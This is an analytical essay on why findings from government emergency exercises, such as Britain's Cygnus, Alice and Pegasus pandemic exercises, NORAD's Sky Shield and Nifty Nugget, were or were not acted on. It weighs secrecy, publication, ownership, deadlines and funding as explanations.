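Some scholars doubt that organisations always intend to carry out their plans. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called certain emergency plans "fantasy documents". An organisation can write a useful plan for a fire because it has experience of fires. Clarke argued that when it plans for something far outside its experience, the plan mainly persuades people that the organisation has the danger under control.

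Clarke's cases included American plans for surviving a nuclear war, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station on Long Island, and cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska. The planners weren't necessarily lying. They often compared the unfamiliar danger to a familiar one, for example by treating an evacuation after a nuclear accident like an evacuation before a storm, and the comparison made the plan look more realistic than it was.

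The political scientist Thomas Birkland extended the idea to official lessons in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009). After a disaster, people in authority need to show they have done something. A list of lessons meets that need even if it misses the real causes. Because it is hard to test whether anyone has learned anything, the document usually goes unread after publication.

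This account fits some of the evidence. The board overseeing the Cygnus programme listed unfinished work as "completed". The Cabinet Office has marked Hallett's recommendation for simpler structures as "closed" because the government created a new ministerial committee, although an earlier committee for emergencies stopped meeting after February 2017.

Birkland's argument fits the exercise reports less well. After Cygnus, Public Health England wrote that Britain's plans were insufficient for a severe pandemic, which an agency that wanted to reassure people is unlikely to have written. The draft pandemic flu bill also turned out to be useful. The argument also risks being applied to too many cases, because any unimplemented lesson can look symbolic afterwards, including one that officials meant to carry out until the money ran out. It is most persuasive where officials declare a lesson learned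 without changing anything that a test could measure.

### When declining a fix is sound

A government may be right to decline an expensive fix. The £50 million fix is worth paying for at a yearly risk of 2% but only breaks even at 0.5%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a rare event that precisely. It also only breaks even if the risk is 2% but the fix works one time in four. Even a fix that returns four times its cost should wait if spending the same money elsewhere would return six times.

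Precautions can also be excessive. Healy and Malhotra thought the United States might have paid too much attention to airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and said they didn't know the best balance between relief and preparedness. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) presents a model in which voters may punish a politician for precautions that later look wasteful, which gives a government some reason to spend carefully.

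An ignored warning is weak evidence of neglect, because hindsight makes good decisions look negligent. Suppose a government sensibly declines 20 fixes, each for a separate event with a 2% yearly chance. The chance that at least one of those events happens within ten years is 98%. An inquiry will then find a warning, a proposed fix and a refusal, and will probably not examine the 19 other refusals that saved money.

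Records made before the event are much better evidence:

| What to check | Suggests sound priority-setting | Suggests neglect |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Someone with authority compared the cost with the likely benefit | There was no decision, or the reasons appeared only afterwards |
| The money | It went to something with a better expected return | Nobody can identify a better use |
| Cheap fixes from the same exercise | Officials completed them | They stalled too |
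| The emergency plan | Planners stopped relying on the missing capability | The plan still assumed it |
| Later review | Officials looked again on a set date or when the risk changed | A temporary pause had no end |

The Pentagon's 1960 decision not to put its air defence computers underground does fairly well on these tests, because officials weighed the cost against the likely benefit. The decision to pause pandemic work for no-deal planning has mixed results. Officials had a serious reason for it, but the board didn't meet to review it for a year, and cheap work stalled as well as expensive projects. Alice does worst, because nobody decided against most of its unfinished actions.

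Researchers could use the same kind of record to test the two common explanations across many exercises. If money is the main obstacle, cheap fixes should succeed far more often than expensive ones, regardless of who is responsible for them. If responsibility is the main obstacle, cheap fixes that need several departments should fail more often than equally cheap ones that need only one. UKHSA already tracks how long each of its lessons should take and whether staff have completed it. For this test, it would also need to record the cost of each fix and the number of organisations that have to act.

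## Evidence on secrecy and publication

Governments often keep closed the records that outsiders need to tell sound priority-setting from neglect. In the Covid-19 inquiry's first report, Hallett called a lack of openness a "possible cause" of British inaction, because wider publication might have prompted others to comment and respond. But secrecy can explain why a finding was not acted on only if it kept the finding from someone who could have helped. Testing that explanation requires comparing who could read each finding at the time with what happened to it next.

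### Who could read Cygnus and Alice

The Cygnus report was marked "Official – Sensitive", according to TableTap, an anonymous website about emergency exercises. This marking belongs to the lowest of Britain's three classification levels, although the site describes the report as classified. Every local resilience forum was on the distribution list, and the report was due to go on ResilienceDirect, a secure website for emergency responders. Councils belong to these forums, so some of their staff should have been able to read it.

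The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils nationally, did not know the conclusions and obtained the report only after another body brought legal proceedings in 2020. Peters (2023), in *Lloyd*, reported that Whitehall had kept the lessons secret from local government. That claim is too broad if the forums received their copies, though being on a distribution list doesn't show that anyone opened the document. Only 8 of the 42 forums had taken part, partly because others dropped out when the exercise was postponed from 2014 to 2016, so for most of them it would have been a long report about an event they hadn't attended.

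Some organisations outside government had no access to the findings of Exercise Cygnus, so they could neither learn from it nor contribute to the discussion that followed. Hallett names the Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers among them.

The Sunday Telegraph reported on the exercise in March 2020, and Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, began a legal campaign for the full report. The health department resisted, citing an exemption in freedom of information law for policy still being developed. In May the Guardian published a leaked copy. The department released the report in October 2020, four years after the exercise. TableTap attributes the release to Qureshi's campaign, orders from the information regulator and pressure from the media.

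The department's reason would have been stronger in 2017, when officials were starting work on the lessons. By spring 2020 they had paused several of the projects, and the pandemic the policy was meant for had begun.

Far fewer people read the report on Alice. No council took part in the exercise, and nobody sent the report to local government. The LGA learned of the exercise through the inquiry in autumn 2022. openDemocracy reported that the LGA's chief executive, Mark Lloyd, called the lack of disclosure "surprising and regrettable" and said that knowing about the discussion of quarantine would have changed local emergency planning.

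By then the Alice report had been public for about a year. The UK Health Security Agency had released it in October 2021, after a freedom of information request from Qureshi. A document can evidently be public and still not reach an organisation that would have used it. A central list of exercises would have helped the LGA more than a release to one applicant.

Secrecy doesn't explain why the central government failed to act on Cygnus or Alice. Ministers discussed Cygnus four months after the exercise, and officials worked on its lessons for years. The health department had commissioned Alice and held the table with the blank column. David Cameron, Prime Minister at the time of Alice, accepted that there had been failures to follow through on its recommendations, according to NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 week 2*.

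The restricted circulation probably did more harm locally. Care homes and councils would have had to take in patients discharged from hospital, and they could have planned for staff absence without waiting for a minister. *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry* (Ford, 2026) reported the inquiry's later finding that poor local planning contributed to the pandemic's devastating impact on adult social care. It is uncertain how much those plans would have improved with earlier access. Lloyd was speaking with hindsight. The quarantine options paper that Alice called for did not exist, so councils would have learned that quarantine was an unresolved question.

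### A leak in Washington

HHS marked its October 2019 draft report on the Crimson Contagion exercise "do not distribute", but The New York Times published it on 19 March 2020, 58 days after the first confirmed US case of COVID-19.

The leak came too late to test whether publicity would have led officials to act on the findings, because the government was already responding to the pandemic. Officials had been seeking money since February, and President Trump had put FEMA in charge of the response the day before the leak.

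A public report in October might have affected Congress more than HHS. HHS already knew the findings. Only Congress could provide the money, and its members can't easily act on a draft they aren't supposed to see. But public audit reports had contained similar findings for years, and Congress and the agencies had left those unresolved too.

### Thirty-five years of silence on Sky Shield

NORAD could not hide exercises that grounded civilian flights across the continent, but most of the results stayed secret until 1997, 35 to 37 years after the exercises.

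At first there was a very good reason to keep exercise findings secret. The finding that radar missed low-flying bombers showed how to attack the United States. If it had been published, the Soviet Union could have used it at once by changing its pilots' orders, while NORAD would have needed years to build more radars.

That reason did not hold for all 35 years. By the mid-1980s the military had retired the SAGE computers that had performed so badly, but the results stayed secret for more than a decade afterwards. The delay mainly made it harder to hold anyone accountable. By the time the results were released, the officers responsible had left, Congress had long since stopped funding the system, and a historian checking whether anyone had closed the low-altitude gap had to look for papers that might no longer exist.

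NORAD briefed the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the finding, so the people in charge knew about it despite the secrecy. But the secrecy kept taxpayers and most of Congress from comparing the results with the defences they were paying for.

### Fallex 62 and the Spiegel affair

In September 1962 NATO ran Fallex 62, a staff exercise that began with a Soviet nuclear attack on Western Europe. On 8 October the news magazine Der Spiegel published a long article on the state of the West German army. Its title translates roughly as "Conditionally prepared for defence", which was NATO's lowest grade of readiness. The article described an army short of men and equipment, and an exercise in which medical services collapsed and millions of civilians died.

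Police occupied the magazine's offices on 26 October. They arrested its publisher, Rudolf Augstein, and several colleagues on suspicion of treason. After the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, intervened by telephone, Spanish police detained the article's main author, Conrad Ahlers, who was on holiday in Spain. Strauss at first denied any part in the affair. Crowds protested, the Free Democrats pulled their ministers out of the coalition, and Strauss lost office. Augstein spent 103 days in custody. In May 1965 the Federal Court of Justice declined to try Augstein and Ahlers for lack of evidence that they had knowingly betrayed state secrets.

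The affair is ambiguous evidence about the effects of publishing exercise findings, although it is often cited as a victory for press freedom. The article gave the public a clear account of serious weaknesses within weeks, far faster than any official release described here. The arrests then shifted attention from the army's shortages to the minister's conduct. The publicity forced Strauss out of the ministry, but his departure did not fix the shortages of soldiers and hospital beds.

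The prosecution also shows that officials who can treat an embarrassing report as a military secret can punish critics, whether or not an enemy would have learned anything from it. A count of unfixed findings would not include this harm.

### The case for secrecy

Sky Shield supports the argument that adversaries could exploit a published weakness, since an air force that knew radar coverage was poor at low altitude could fly under it. The argument is weaker for natural pandemics, because publishing a shortage of care workers doesn't change how an influenza virus spreads. Some pandemic findings, such as which pathogens laboratories cannot detect, could still help someone planning a deliberate release. But most of the Cygnus lessons were about roles, guidance and staffing, and would probably have been little use to an attacker.

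Fear of public alarm is a weaker argument for secrecy in the British case. The government publishes a National Risk Register, which the Cabinet Office describes as the public version of its confidential risk assessment. The 2017 edition warned that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people. That year Public Health England completed the Cygnus report, but the government withheld the report's conclusion that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. That conclusion may well be more alarming than the possible death toll, but it is also the one that a care home or a voter could do something about.

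The best-supported argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour. In the research on after-action reports, people who expected blame wrote less about what they might have done differently. An official who knows that a newspaper will quote the report may avoid admitting that a plan doesn't exist, which defeats the purpose of the exercise.

Exercise Solaris, a tabletop exercise held to help design Britain's 2025 pandemic exercise, Pegasus, offers a small counterexample. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* described critical feedback from 17 local resilience forums that had taken part in Solaris, including complaints of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. All 38 English forums still took part in Pegasus, according to evidence given to the UK Parliament. However, the forums may have been readier to criticise national guidance than their own mistakes, and their attendance does not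 show how frankly people spoke.

Secrecy can also make insiders overconfident. Oliver Letwin, who was responsible for resilience in Cameron's government, told the inquiry that he stayed out of pandemic planning because officials had told him the country was already "well prepared". Outside readers might have challenged that assurance.

### Between full secrecy and full publication

A government can release part of a report. For Sky Shield, NORAD could have withheld the altitudes and tracking rates but published how many corrective actions it had agreed and how many it had finished. NATO did something similar when it released the audit of its lessons process. The released text showed how few lessons the alliance had formally recognised as learned, but did not list the rest. However, the organisation with the most to hide usually decides what to redact.

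Legislators with security clearance can see findings that are withheld from the public. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reads secret material and publishes reports with sensitive passages removed, although its remit covers the intelligence agencies rather than emergency exercises. West Germany went further in 1966, when members of its parliament rehearsed as an emergency committee in the government's bunker during the Fallex 66 exercise. Politicians who attend an exercise can ask about its findings a year later without anyone having to publish them. But they may be reluctant to criticise an exercise in which they performed badly.

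Independent auditors can check individual repairs and report only the totals, but they need access to the documents. Congress's auditors sometimes could not get documents when they reviewed the military's command computers in 1979.

None of these options would have given care home managers the Cygnus findings. To reach them, the health department could have sent a restricted version to care providers' associations, the Royal College of Nursing and the Local Government Association. Hundreds of people outside central government had already taken part in the exercise, so a few dozen more readers would have added little risk.

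### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett's 2024 report recommended that, after every civil emergency exercise, each of the UK's governments publish a report on the findings within three months and, within six, an action plan naming the body responsible for each step. They should also keep the reports and plans in a single online archive. The only exception is for national security.

The government accepted part of this. According to Markson, it said it would aim to publish findings from its largest exercises, known as Tier 1, within three months, but that it might take up to 12. The Cabinet Office's July 2025 update mentions only the 12-month figure, and officials were still working out how to build the archive.

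Pegasus was the first large test of these promises. UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a ministerial statement, called it the largest simulation of a pandemic in British history, with every government department and the devolved governments taking part. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, so participants could not reuse their plans for influenza or Covid-19 unchanged. The three main exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the disease's emergence, its containment (which Cygnus had not tested) and its mitigation.

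A minister told the House of Lords in January that about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase of the exercise (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Organisers also ran 16 focus groups and four population surveys, involving 2,000 members of the public. Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, objected that separate days with breaks in between could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. The minister answered that the main aim was to ensure that the right processes were in place and that people knew one another. The exercise could test that, but because of the breaks it can show less about staff absence or exhausted decision-makers in the third month of a pandemic.

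In the same debate, Lord Scriven described an early finding, that local forums were clearer about their roles after Pegasus but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. The minister pointed to £460 million for health and to a pilot scheme for the forums, and hoped decisions on further funding would follow.

A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for the summer of 2026. Dalton (2025), in *Disease Control*, a written answer from a health minister, explained that a single report would cover all four phases. That makes it unclear when the inquiry's clock should start:

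| Starting point | Findings due (3 months) | Action plan due (6 months) | Government's outer limit for findings (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of live play, 5 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| End of the recovery phase, assumed here to be 31 August 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 28 February 2027 | 31 August 2027 |

The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) promised the full report for "winter 2026". There was no sign of it by 5 December 2026. By then the government had missed both the inquiry's deadline and its own outer limit if the time is counted from live play, but it was well within its own limit if the time is counted from the recovery phase. Winter had barely begun, so the date promised in the strategy had not passed.

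Officials had announced the fourth phase by 16 September 2025, before the first exercise day (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and Hallett had asked for exercises that cover every stage of a pandemic, so there is no reason to think they added it to buy time. But nothing required them to hold back the findings on the first three phases until the fourth was over. In January 2026 the minister expected an initial findings report "imminently", and by March the government was using early findings. It could have published a short report on the three completed phases then and reported on the fourth, recovery, later.

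The March strategy is the nearest thing to a public response so far. National Health Executive reports that it draws heavily on Pegasus and includes a draft bill covering all kinds of pandemic, better services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory supplies. The government wants the improvements in England in place by 2030. Several measures also follow from Covid-19, and some resemble unfinished work from much earlier exercises. Until the full report appears, readers can't tell which measures address problems in Pegasus, or which Pegasus findings the strategy left out.

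Some participants acted without waiting for publication. Public Health Wales' *PHW EPRR Annual Report 25.26* (2026) records that the agency updated its emergency plan to reflect lessons from Covid-19 and Pegasus. It could do so because its staff had taken part in the exercise, whereas organisations that were not represented have to wait for the exercise report.

The delay will matter more if the government holds one Tier 1 exercise a year until 2030, as planned. A report that takes 12 months will arrive when the next exercise is already under way, too late for the exercise's planners to include a test of the fixes.

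### Tracking progress in public

In November 2025 the Cabinet Office launched an online dashboard that lists the Covid-19 inquiry's recommendations, the government's response to each and the latest progress. Anyone can download the data. Previously, readers had to search through separate official papers to find out what had happened to a recommendation.

The dashboard's first user guide, the UK government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025), gives only two statuses. "Open" means that work is under way, and "closed" means that the government has fully implemented the recommendation. Neither status covers a recommendation that ministers have rejected, such as the one for an independent statutory body. Closure also does not require a test. The Cabinet Office had already closed the recommendation for published reports on preparedness on the basis of a minister's annual statement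 to Parliament, although Hallett had criticised the lack of any commitment to a full published analysis. The Cabinet Office redesigned the dashboard in November 2026, according to its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025, since updated), so these categories may have changed.

The UK government's tracker for the Grenfell Tower inquiry, *Progress report September 2026* (2026), states in advance what must happen for each recommendation to count as complete. Officials can still choose an easy standard, but they can't lower it later without someone noticing.

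Both trackers follow the recommendations of public inquiries, which only examine an exercise after something has gone badly wrong. The most interesting plan for ordinary exercises is the "Cold Case" review promised in the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). Officials will go back through old debrief reports and check that they were dealt with satisfactorily. If the government publishes the results, they could provide the completion rate that most of the audits lack.

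### Whether publication gets findings fixed

If secrecy were the main obstacle, published findings should have done much better than secret ones. The cases in the table don't show that.

| Weakness | Who could read about it at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber force's ground command posts might not survive (1958) | Air Force and Pentagon leaders | Permanent airborne post in about 2½ years |
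| Radar missed low-flying bombers (1960–62) | NORAD and the Joint Chiefs | Date of any repair unknown |
| US military computers unsuited to a crisis (1979) | Anyone, in a public audit | Replacement still in planning almost two years later |
| Too few British public health staff for a long outbreak (2005) | Anyone, in a journal article from 2006 | No system for mass contact tracing by 2020 |
| Quarantine plan needed (Alice, 2016) | Participants and health officials | Never completed |
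| Plans for excess deaths inadequate (Cygnus, 2016) | Ministers, officials and, in principle, local forums | Framework still in draft in June 2020 |

The fastest repair in the table followed a secret finding, while two published findings went unfixed for years. The 2005 case is particularly strong evidence that publication is not enough. After the SARS outbreak, Britain's Health Protection Agency wrote that the public health system had limited capacity to add staff in a prolonged outbreak, and that contact tracing and isolation had worked in other countries without a vaccine or a rapid test. A public review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic then warned that a more severe one would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Officials, journalists and members of Parliament could have read both documents, but Britain still had to build its testing and tracing system from scratch when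 Covid-19 arrived.

Britain had earlier published a report on Winter Willow, a 2007 influenza exercise. According to TableTap, the report came out that August, about six months after the exercise, and its main finding was the need to plan for mass burials. If that is right, the government disclosed the weakness in 2007, found it again in 2016 and had still not finished the planning in 2020.

Six cases aren't enough to measure the effect of publication. Governments keep the most dangerous military weaknesses secret and may also spend the most money fixing them, which would make secrecy look more helpful than it is. The problems identified in the public findings may also have been harder to fix. Putting a report in a journal or on a website doesn't guarantee that it attracts any attention, as the LGA's experience with Alice shows.

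Intense publicity has had some effect. The minister told the Lords that Pegasus came out of one of Hallett's recommendations, so a public inquiry led the government to hold a much larger exercise and promise a report on it. In 2018, when the programme missed its first deadline, nobody outside government could press for the Cygnus lessons to be implemented.

Publication would probably have helped most with the failures that cost little to fix. An LGA official who saw the Alice report in 2016 could have asked who was writing the quarantine plan, and the health department would have had to name someone or admit that nobody was. Publication would probably have helped less with social care, which also needed money and staff, because the directors of social services already knew they were short of both.

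## Cases in which exercise findings were acted on

The stalled findings described so far often lacked an owner, a deadline or money. If those gaps explain the failures, the findings that officials acted on should usually have had what the others lacked. Exercises at American nuclear power plants, a US mobilisation exercise in 1978, a British Ebola exercise in 2015 and a South Korean tabletop exercise in 2019 led to changes, although some were small and others took years.

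### Nuclear power plants

The United States has unusually strict rules for following up exercises at its nuclear power plants. These exercises rehearse an accident rather than an attack. FEMA's *Publication of Radiological Emergency Preparedness (REP) Program Strategic Review Draft Final Recommendations* (1998) traces the programme to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Authorities near a plant must meet 16 planning standards and hold an exercise with the operator every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, oversees preparations on the site. FEMA oversees those of state and local authorities within ten miles of the plant, as GAO's *Emergency Preparedness* (2013) explains.

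FEMA's evaluators sort failures into two levels. A Level 1 finding raises doubt about whether the authorities could protect people living near the plant, and they have 120 days to correct it. A Level 2 finding would not endanger the public by itself, and the correction can wait until the next exercise.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, FEMA must promptly notify state officials in writing of any deficiencies. The state must then amend its plan or take other measures, such as a remedial exercise, to show FEMA's regional administrator that it has corrected them. A remedial exercise retests deficiencies serious enough to affect public health and safety. A revised plan may be enough for some others, but in every case someone outside the responsible authority decides whether the deficiency has been corrected.

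FEMA can't punish a county that fails an exercise, but it reports its findings to the NRC, which can issue a notice of violation, fine the plant's operator or shut down the reactor, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. If the NRC concludes that the authorities might be unable to protect the public, and the faults remain after four months, it has to decide whether to close the plant until someone fixes them. The operator loses income when a reactor is shut, so it has good reason to help the county buy radios or train bus drivers. Operators also pay fees towards FEMA's reviews.

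This arrangement depends on the local authorities wanting the plant to run. The state and local governments refused to take part in a 1986 exercise at Shoreham, the Long Island plant in Lee Clarke's study of fantasy documents. GAO's *Emergency Planning* (1986) reported that FEMA cited five deficiencies but could not measure the governments' preparedness. The company had no way to make the governments take part, and the plant never entered commercial operation.

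The programme was weaker in its early years. GAO's *Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Powerplants* found that FEMA had approved preparations at only 18 of 53 operating sites and that its evaluations were not always consistent. In 1984, GAO's *Further Actions Needed To Improve Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Powerplants* reported that FEMA had no agency-wide system for tracking deficiencies and recommended one that would follow each deficiency until it was corrected. GAO now lists that recommendation as implemented, with the note "Action was completed and verified", which is firmer than the "Closed" beside its 1981 recommendations on missile warning.

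These sources describe the rules in more detail than the results, and they don't give a national figure for how many findings the authorities correct on time. A researcher could calculate one from the final after-action reports on FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness* page.

Critics have long complained that experienced participants can predict the scenarios. For years most exercises escalated steadily and ended in a large release of radiation. In 2011 the NRC required operators to vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle and to include an attack on the plant and an accident that releases little or no radiation. Familiar scenarios make it easy to retest a remedy, but they also let an authority pass by learning what to expect. The exercises also reveal little about how the public would behave, as GAO pointed out in 2013.

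FEMA did not always complete even its own corrective actions from national exercises. Its power plant exercises, by contrast, have deadlines, repeat demonstrations and a regulator that can act on FEMA's findings. The stricter system therefore doesn't seem to depend on an unusually diligent agency.

### Nifty Nugget

In the autumn of 1978 the US government spent 21 days rehearsing the reinforcement of Europe against a sudden attack by the Soviet Union and its allies. No troops or supplies moved. According to Air Force Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983), 24 military commands and 30 civilian agencies took part.

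The plans failed. *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast*, an official history (Matthews and Holt, 1995), describes military and civilian participants who could not agree on what "mobilization" meant. The scenario required at least 200,000 more soldiers than the Pentagon could locate. One unit had 27 approved airlift requests, each naming a different destination. Most of the roughly 400,000 American troops in the scenario "died" within weeks because ammunition did not reach them.

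The trouble was partly a shortage of aircraft and ships and partly organisational. The Air Force ran military airlift, the Navy ran sealift, and the Army managed land transport and ports, but nobody combined their plans. *The U.S. Transportation Command* (Burns, 1989), an Army officer's study that draws on the author's work for a 1984 task force, gives the two main recommendations, which were that the three transport agencies should report directly to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in a crisis and that a single manager should be in charge of planning deployments.

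The Joint Chiefs set up the Joint Deployment Agency in May 1979, about six months after the exercise. It built a shared database and brought planners together to correct conflicts in their movement plans, which became much more realistic. But it had no authority to make the transport agencies fix a problem, update their data or meet a deadline, and its two-star general was junior to the officers who ran those agencies. The Joint Chiefs had chosen the remedy that took least from the armed services, which feared losing responsibilities, forces and money in a merger.

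Later exercises showed how well the remedy had worked. Proud Spirit, in November 1980, was easier than Nifty Nugget because it included no simulated combat in Europe and assumed that most American civilians had already gone home. Even so, a computer in WWMCCS, the military's command network, set aside commanders' questions during a busy period, and technicians took twelve hours to retrieve them. Burns reports that the transport agencies' computer systems still could not exchange data properly. Officials were happier with Proud Saber in 1982, particularly with the call-up of reserves.

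After the Nifty Nugget exercise, several studies recommended giving one command authority over some or all military transport. The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved a merger of the land and sea transport agencies in 1981, but the head of the Navy saw "no military utility" in the new command, and Congress banned the merger. In 1984 the Joint Chiefs recommended better computer systems instead. Congress lifted the ban only after a presidential commission on defence management recommended a unified command in 1986. President Reagan ordered the creation of US Transportation Command in April 1987, about eight and a half years after the exercise.

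Even then the new command had little authority in peacetime. Matthews, the command's historian, found that this was because Paul Butcher, then a rear admiral on the Navy staff, had inserted the word "wartime" into its founding plan during the final round of comments. Butcher later became the command's deputy head, saw the difficulties this caused at the start of the Gulf War, and called the change "one of the dumbest things" he had done in a 43-year career.

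During the Gulf War, US Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM) moved nearly 504,000 passengers and 3.6 million tons of dry cargo to the region in seven months. In February 1992, according to USTRANSCOM, the Secretary of Defense gave it authority over most military transport in peace as well as war. This completed the remedy more than 13 years after the exercise.

Nifty Nugget helped persuade politicians to spend more on moving military forces, as did the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran, both in 1979. Air Force officers told Air Force Magazine that the exercise had given them "great political leverage" for new aircraft, because it convinced civilians of shortages the military already knew about.

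A new command could make better use of the available aircraft but could not make up the shortage, and some of the problems lasted. Air Force Magazine's *The Power Projection Shortfall* reported that the capacity to move forces had roughly doubled since 1980 but was still insufficient.

### South Korea's coronavirus exercise

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals and infected 186 people. The government responded by adding isolation rooms and laboratory capacity, and it also created a faster way to approve test kits in an emergency. In 2018 the national disease control agency formed a task force to prepare its laboratories for outbreaks of unknown diseases.

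*Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, describes the work from the agency's point of view. The task force sorted infectious diseases into five groups by symptoms and wrote a testing procedure for each. It also planned regular tabletop exercises. The National's *How South Korea had the edge after table top game came true* reports that on 17 December 2019 about two dozen specialists discussed a scenario in which a family returned from China with pneumonia of unknown cause and infected colleagues and medical staff.

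Lee Sang-won, who led the exercise, called its resemblance to the real outbreak "blind luck" in a Reuters story carried by the Taipei Times (2020). The choice of disease owed less to luck than the timing did. Because of their experience with MERS, the agency's staff had been preparing exercises about a new coronavirus since September 2018.

The Reuters story credits the exercise with both a procedure for finding the pathogen and new testing techniques. Kim and colleagues give the exercise a smaller role, since the procedure already existed. The participants recognised that they needed a test able to detect any human or animal coronavirus. Such a test copies part of a gene that coronaviruses share. Laboratory staff then read the copied sequence to identify the virus, even if nobody has yet designed a specific test for it.

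The agency used the test within weeks:

- 31 December 2019: officials in Wuhan announce an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia.
- 3 January 2020: the task force decides to test suspected patients using its existing procedure, to which it adds the general coronavirus test.
- 7 January: it receives samples from the first suspected patient, who tests negative for 34 pathogens.
- 19 January: a traveller from Wuhan tests positive for a coronavirus. Sequencing confirms the country's first case of Covid-19 the next day.
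- 24 January: all 18 regional public health laboratories can run the general test.
- 31 January: those laboratories and the airport quarantine station can run a test specific to the new virus.
- 9 March: 118 institutions can test about 20,000 samples a day.

The agency was using its new test 21 days after the exercise. The people who noticed the gap also ran the laboratory that could fill it, and they needed no new law or agreement from another department. Other scientists had published suitable methods years earlier. The outbreak in Wuhan then gave the agency an urgent reason to finish.

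The exercise probably saved days rather than months. The agency added the test partly because of news that a coronavirus might be causing the outbreak. On 13 January the World Health Organization posted on its website a method for detecting the new virus specifically, and the agency adapted it and sent it to the regional laboratories. The agency could probably still have confirmed its first case in January without the exercise.

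Testing on a national scale depended much more on the reforms after MERS and on private organisations. On 27 January officials met representatives of more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station, a meeting that *Ten decisive scenes in the COVID-19 epidemic of South Korea* (Hwang, 2020) lists among the turning points. Of the 118 institutions that could test by March, 95 were hospitals. British officials could have read about many of the earlier reforms if anyone had written the briefing paper on South Korea that Exercise Alice called for.

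### The Ebola surge exercise

In March 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, NHS England asked Public Health England to test whether English hospitals could treat several Ebola patients at once. The discussion covered four specialist hospitals, in London, Newcastle, Liverpool and Sheffield. Hallett's inquiry later found that the hospitals were confident they could treat one patient each but had serious concerns about treating more.

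Public Health England's *Report on the Ebola Preparedness Surge Capacity Exercise* (2015) made 30 recommendations. Participants wanted more expertise in treating children, a staffing plan for the four hospitals, and clear rules on when to begin treating patients together. The summary names who should act on each recommendation, although one is addressed to "All organisations". It includes no deadlines. In the same agency's summary of Exercise Alice, eleven months later, the column for who should act is blank.

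Shortly after the Ebola exercise, NHS England and Public Health England started a joint programme for dangerous infections that spread easily, such as Ebola and MERS. It produced agreed procedures for handling suspected cases and set up four new two-bed treatment centres for airborne diseases. Michael Prentice of NHS England told the inquiry that the programme was mainly a response to the continuing threat of airborne diseases such as MERS, SARS and bird flu. The exercise may have helped prompt the programme, but the timing alone doesn't prove this.

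The organisers also tested their plans before the full service was due to start in 2020. Public Health England's *Exercise Broad Street* (2018) describes how 26 people worked through a case of Lassa fever and then one of H7N9 bird flu in January 2018. They used 12 draft procedures covering a patient's progress from first contact to treatment. They identified 17 issues that needed further work, including slow transport of samples and the risk that a junior doctor at night might not recognise a rare disease. They agreed that an NHS England duty officer would coordinate the response but could not establish who would be in charge.

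Because Broad Street was a discussion, it couldn't show whether hospital staff would follow the procedures correctly. But it gave the organisers almost two years to correct the plans.

Hallett calls the programme a notable success for small outbreaks. The Newcastle hospital treated the first two people confirmed to have Covid-19 in Britain. But the programme's designers had planned for "small numbers" of patients, and eight beds for airborne diseases would not have held even the 50 confirmed cases in the Alice scenario. Hallett says public bodies never adequately considered whether Britain could cope with an epidemic of such a disease.

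### Comparing fixed and unfixed findings

The table sets the four successes beside some of the earlier failures. A dash means unknown.

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Money | Penalty | Repeat test | Size of fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults near US nuclear plants | State or local authority | 120 days, or the next exercise | Operators pay fees to FEMA | NRC can shut the reactor | Yes | Usually local | Correction compulsory; national rate unknown |
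| No single manager for US military transport (1978) | Joint Chiefs | – | Paid for an agency, then a command | None | 1980 and 1982 | Large | Weak remedy in 6 months, stronger one in 8½ years |
| No general coronavirus test in South Korea (2019) | Laboratory task force | – | Little needed | None | Used on patients within 3 weeks | Small | Completed |
| English hospitals unready for several Ebola patients (2015) | Named health bodies | Full service due in 2020 | Paid for 8 airborne beds | None | Tabletop in 2018 | Medium | Worked for small numbers |
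| Social care unready for a surge (Cygnus, 2016) | Health department | Early 2018, later extended | Programme short of staff | None | Planned for 2020, not held | Large | Guidance never issued |
| No quarantine plan (Alice, 2016) | None | None | Little needed to write it | None | None | Small | Never completed |
| US military computer network cut users off (1977) | No single manager | Main decisions due December 1981 | About $1 billion on the wider computer programme | None | 1979 | Large | Replacement still in planning in October 1981 |

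The work on social care had an owner and a deadline, but these weren't enough to get the exercise findings implemented. Money wasn't enough either in the case of the Pentagon's computers. Among the cases in which findings were acted on, only the power plants faced a formal penalty, so officials sometimes act without one.

The owner's power over the people who had to change seems to have mattered more. The Korean task force could change its own laboratory's tests, but Britain's health department did not run the councils that paid for much of social care. Military transport is the strongest case because the problem stayed much the same while the owner's powers grew. An agency with only coordinating powers improved the plans but left other conflicts unsettled, and the Pentagon eventually replaced it with a command. Even this comparison is imperfect because the military also bought more aircraft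 and better computers during those years.

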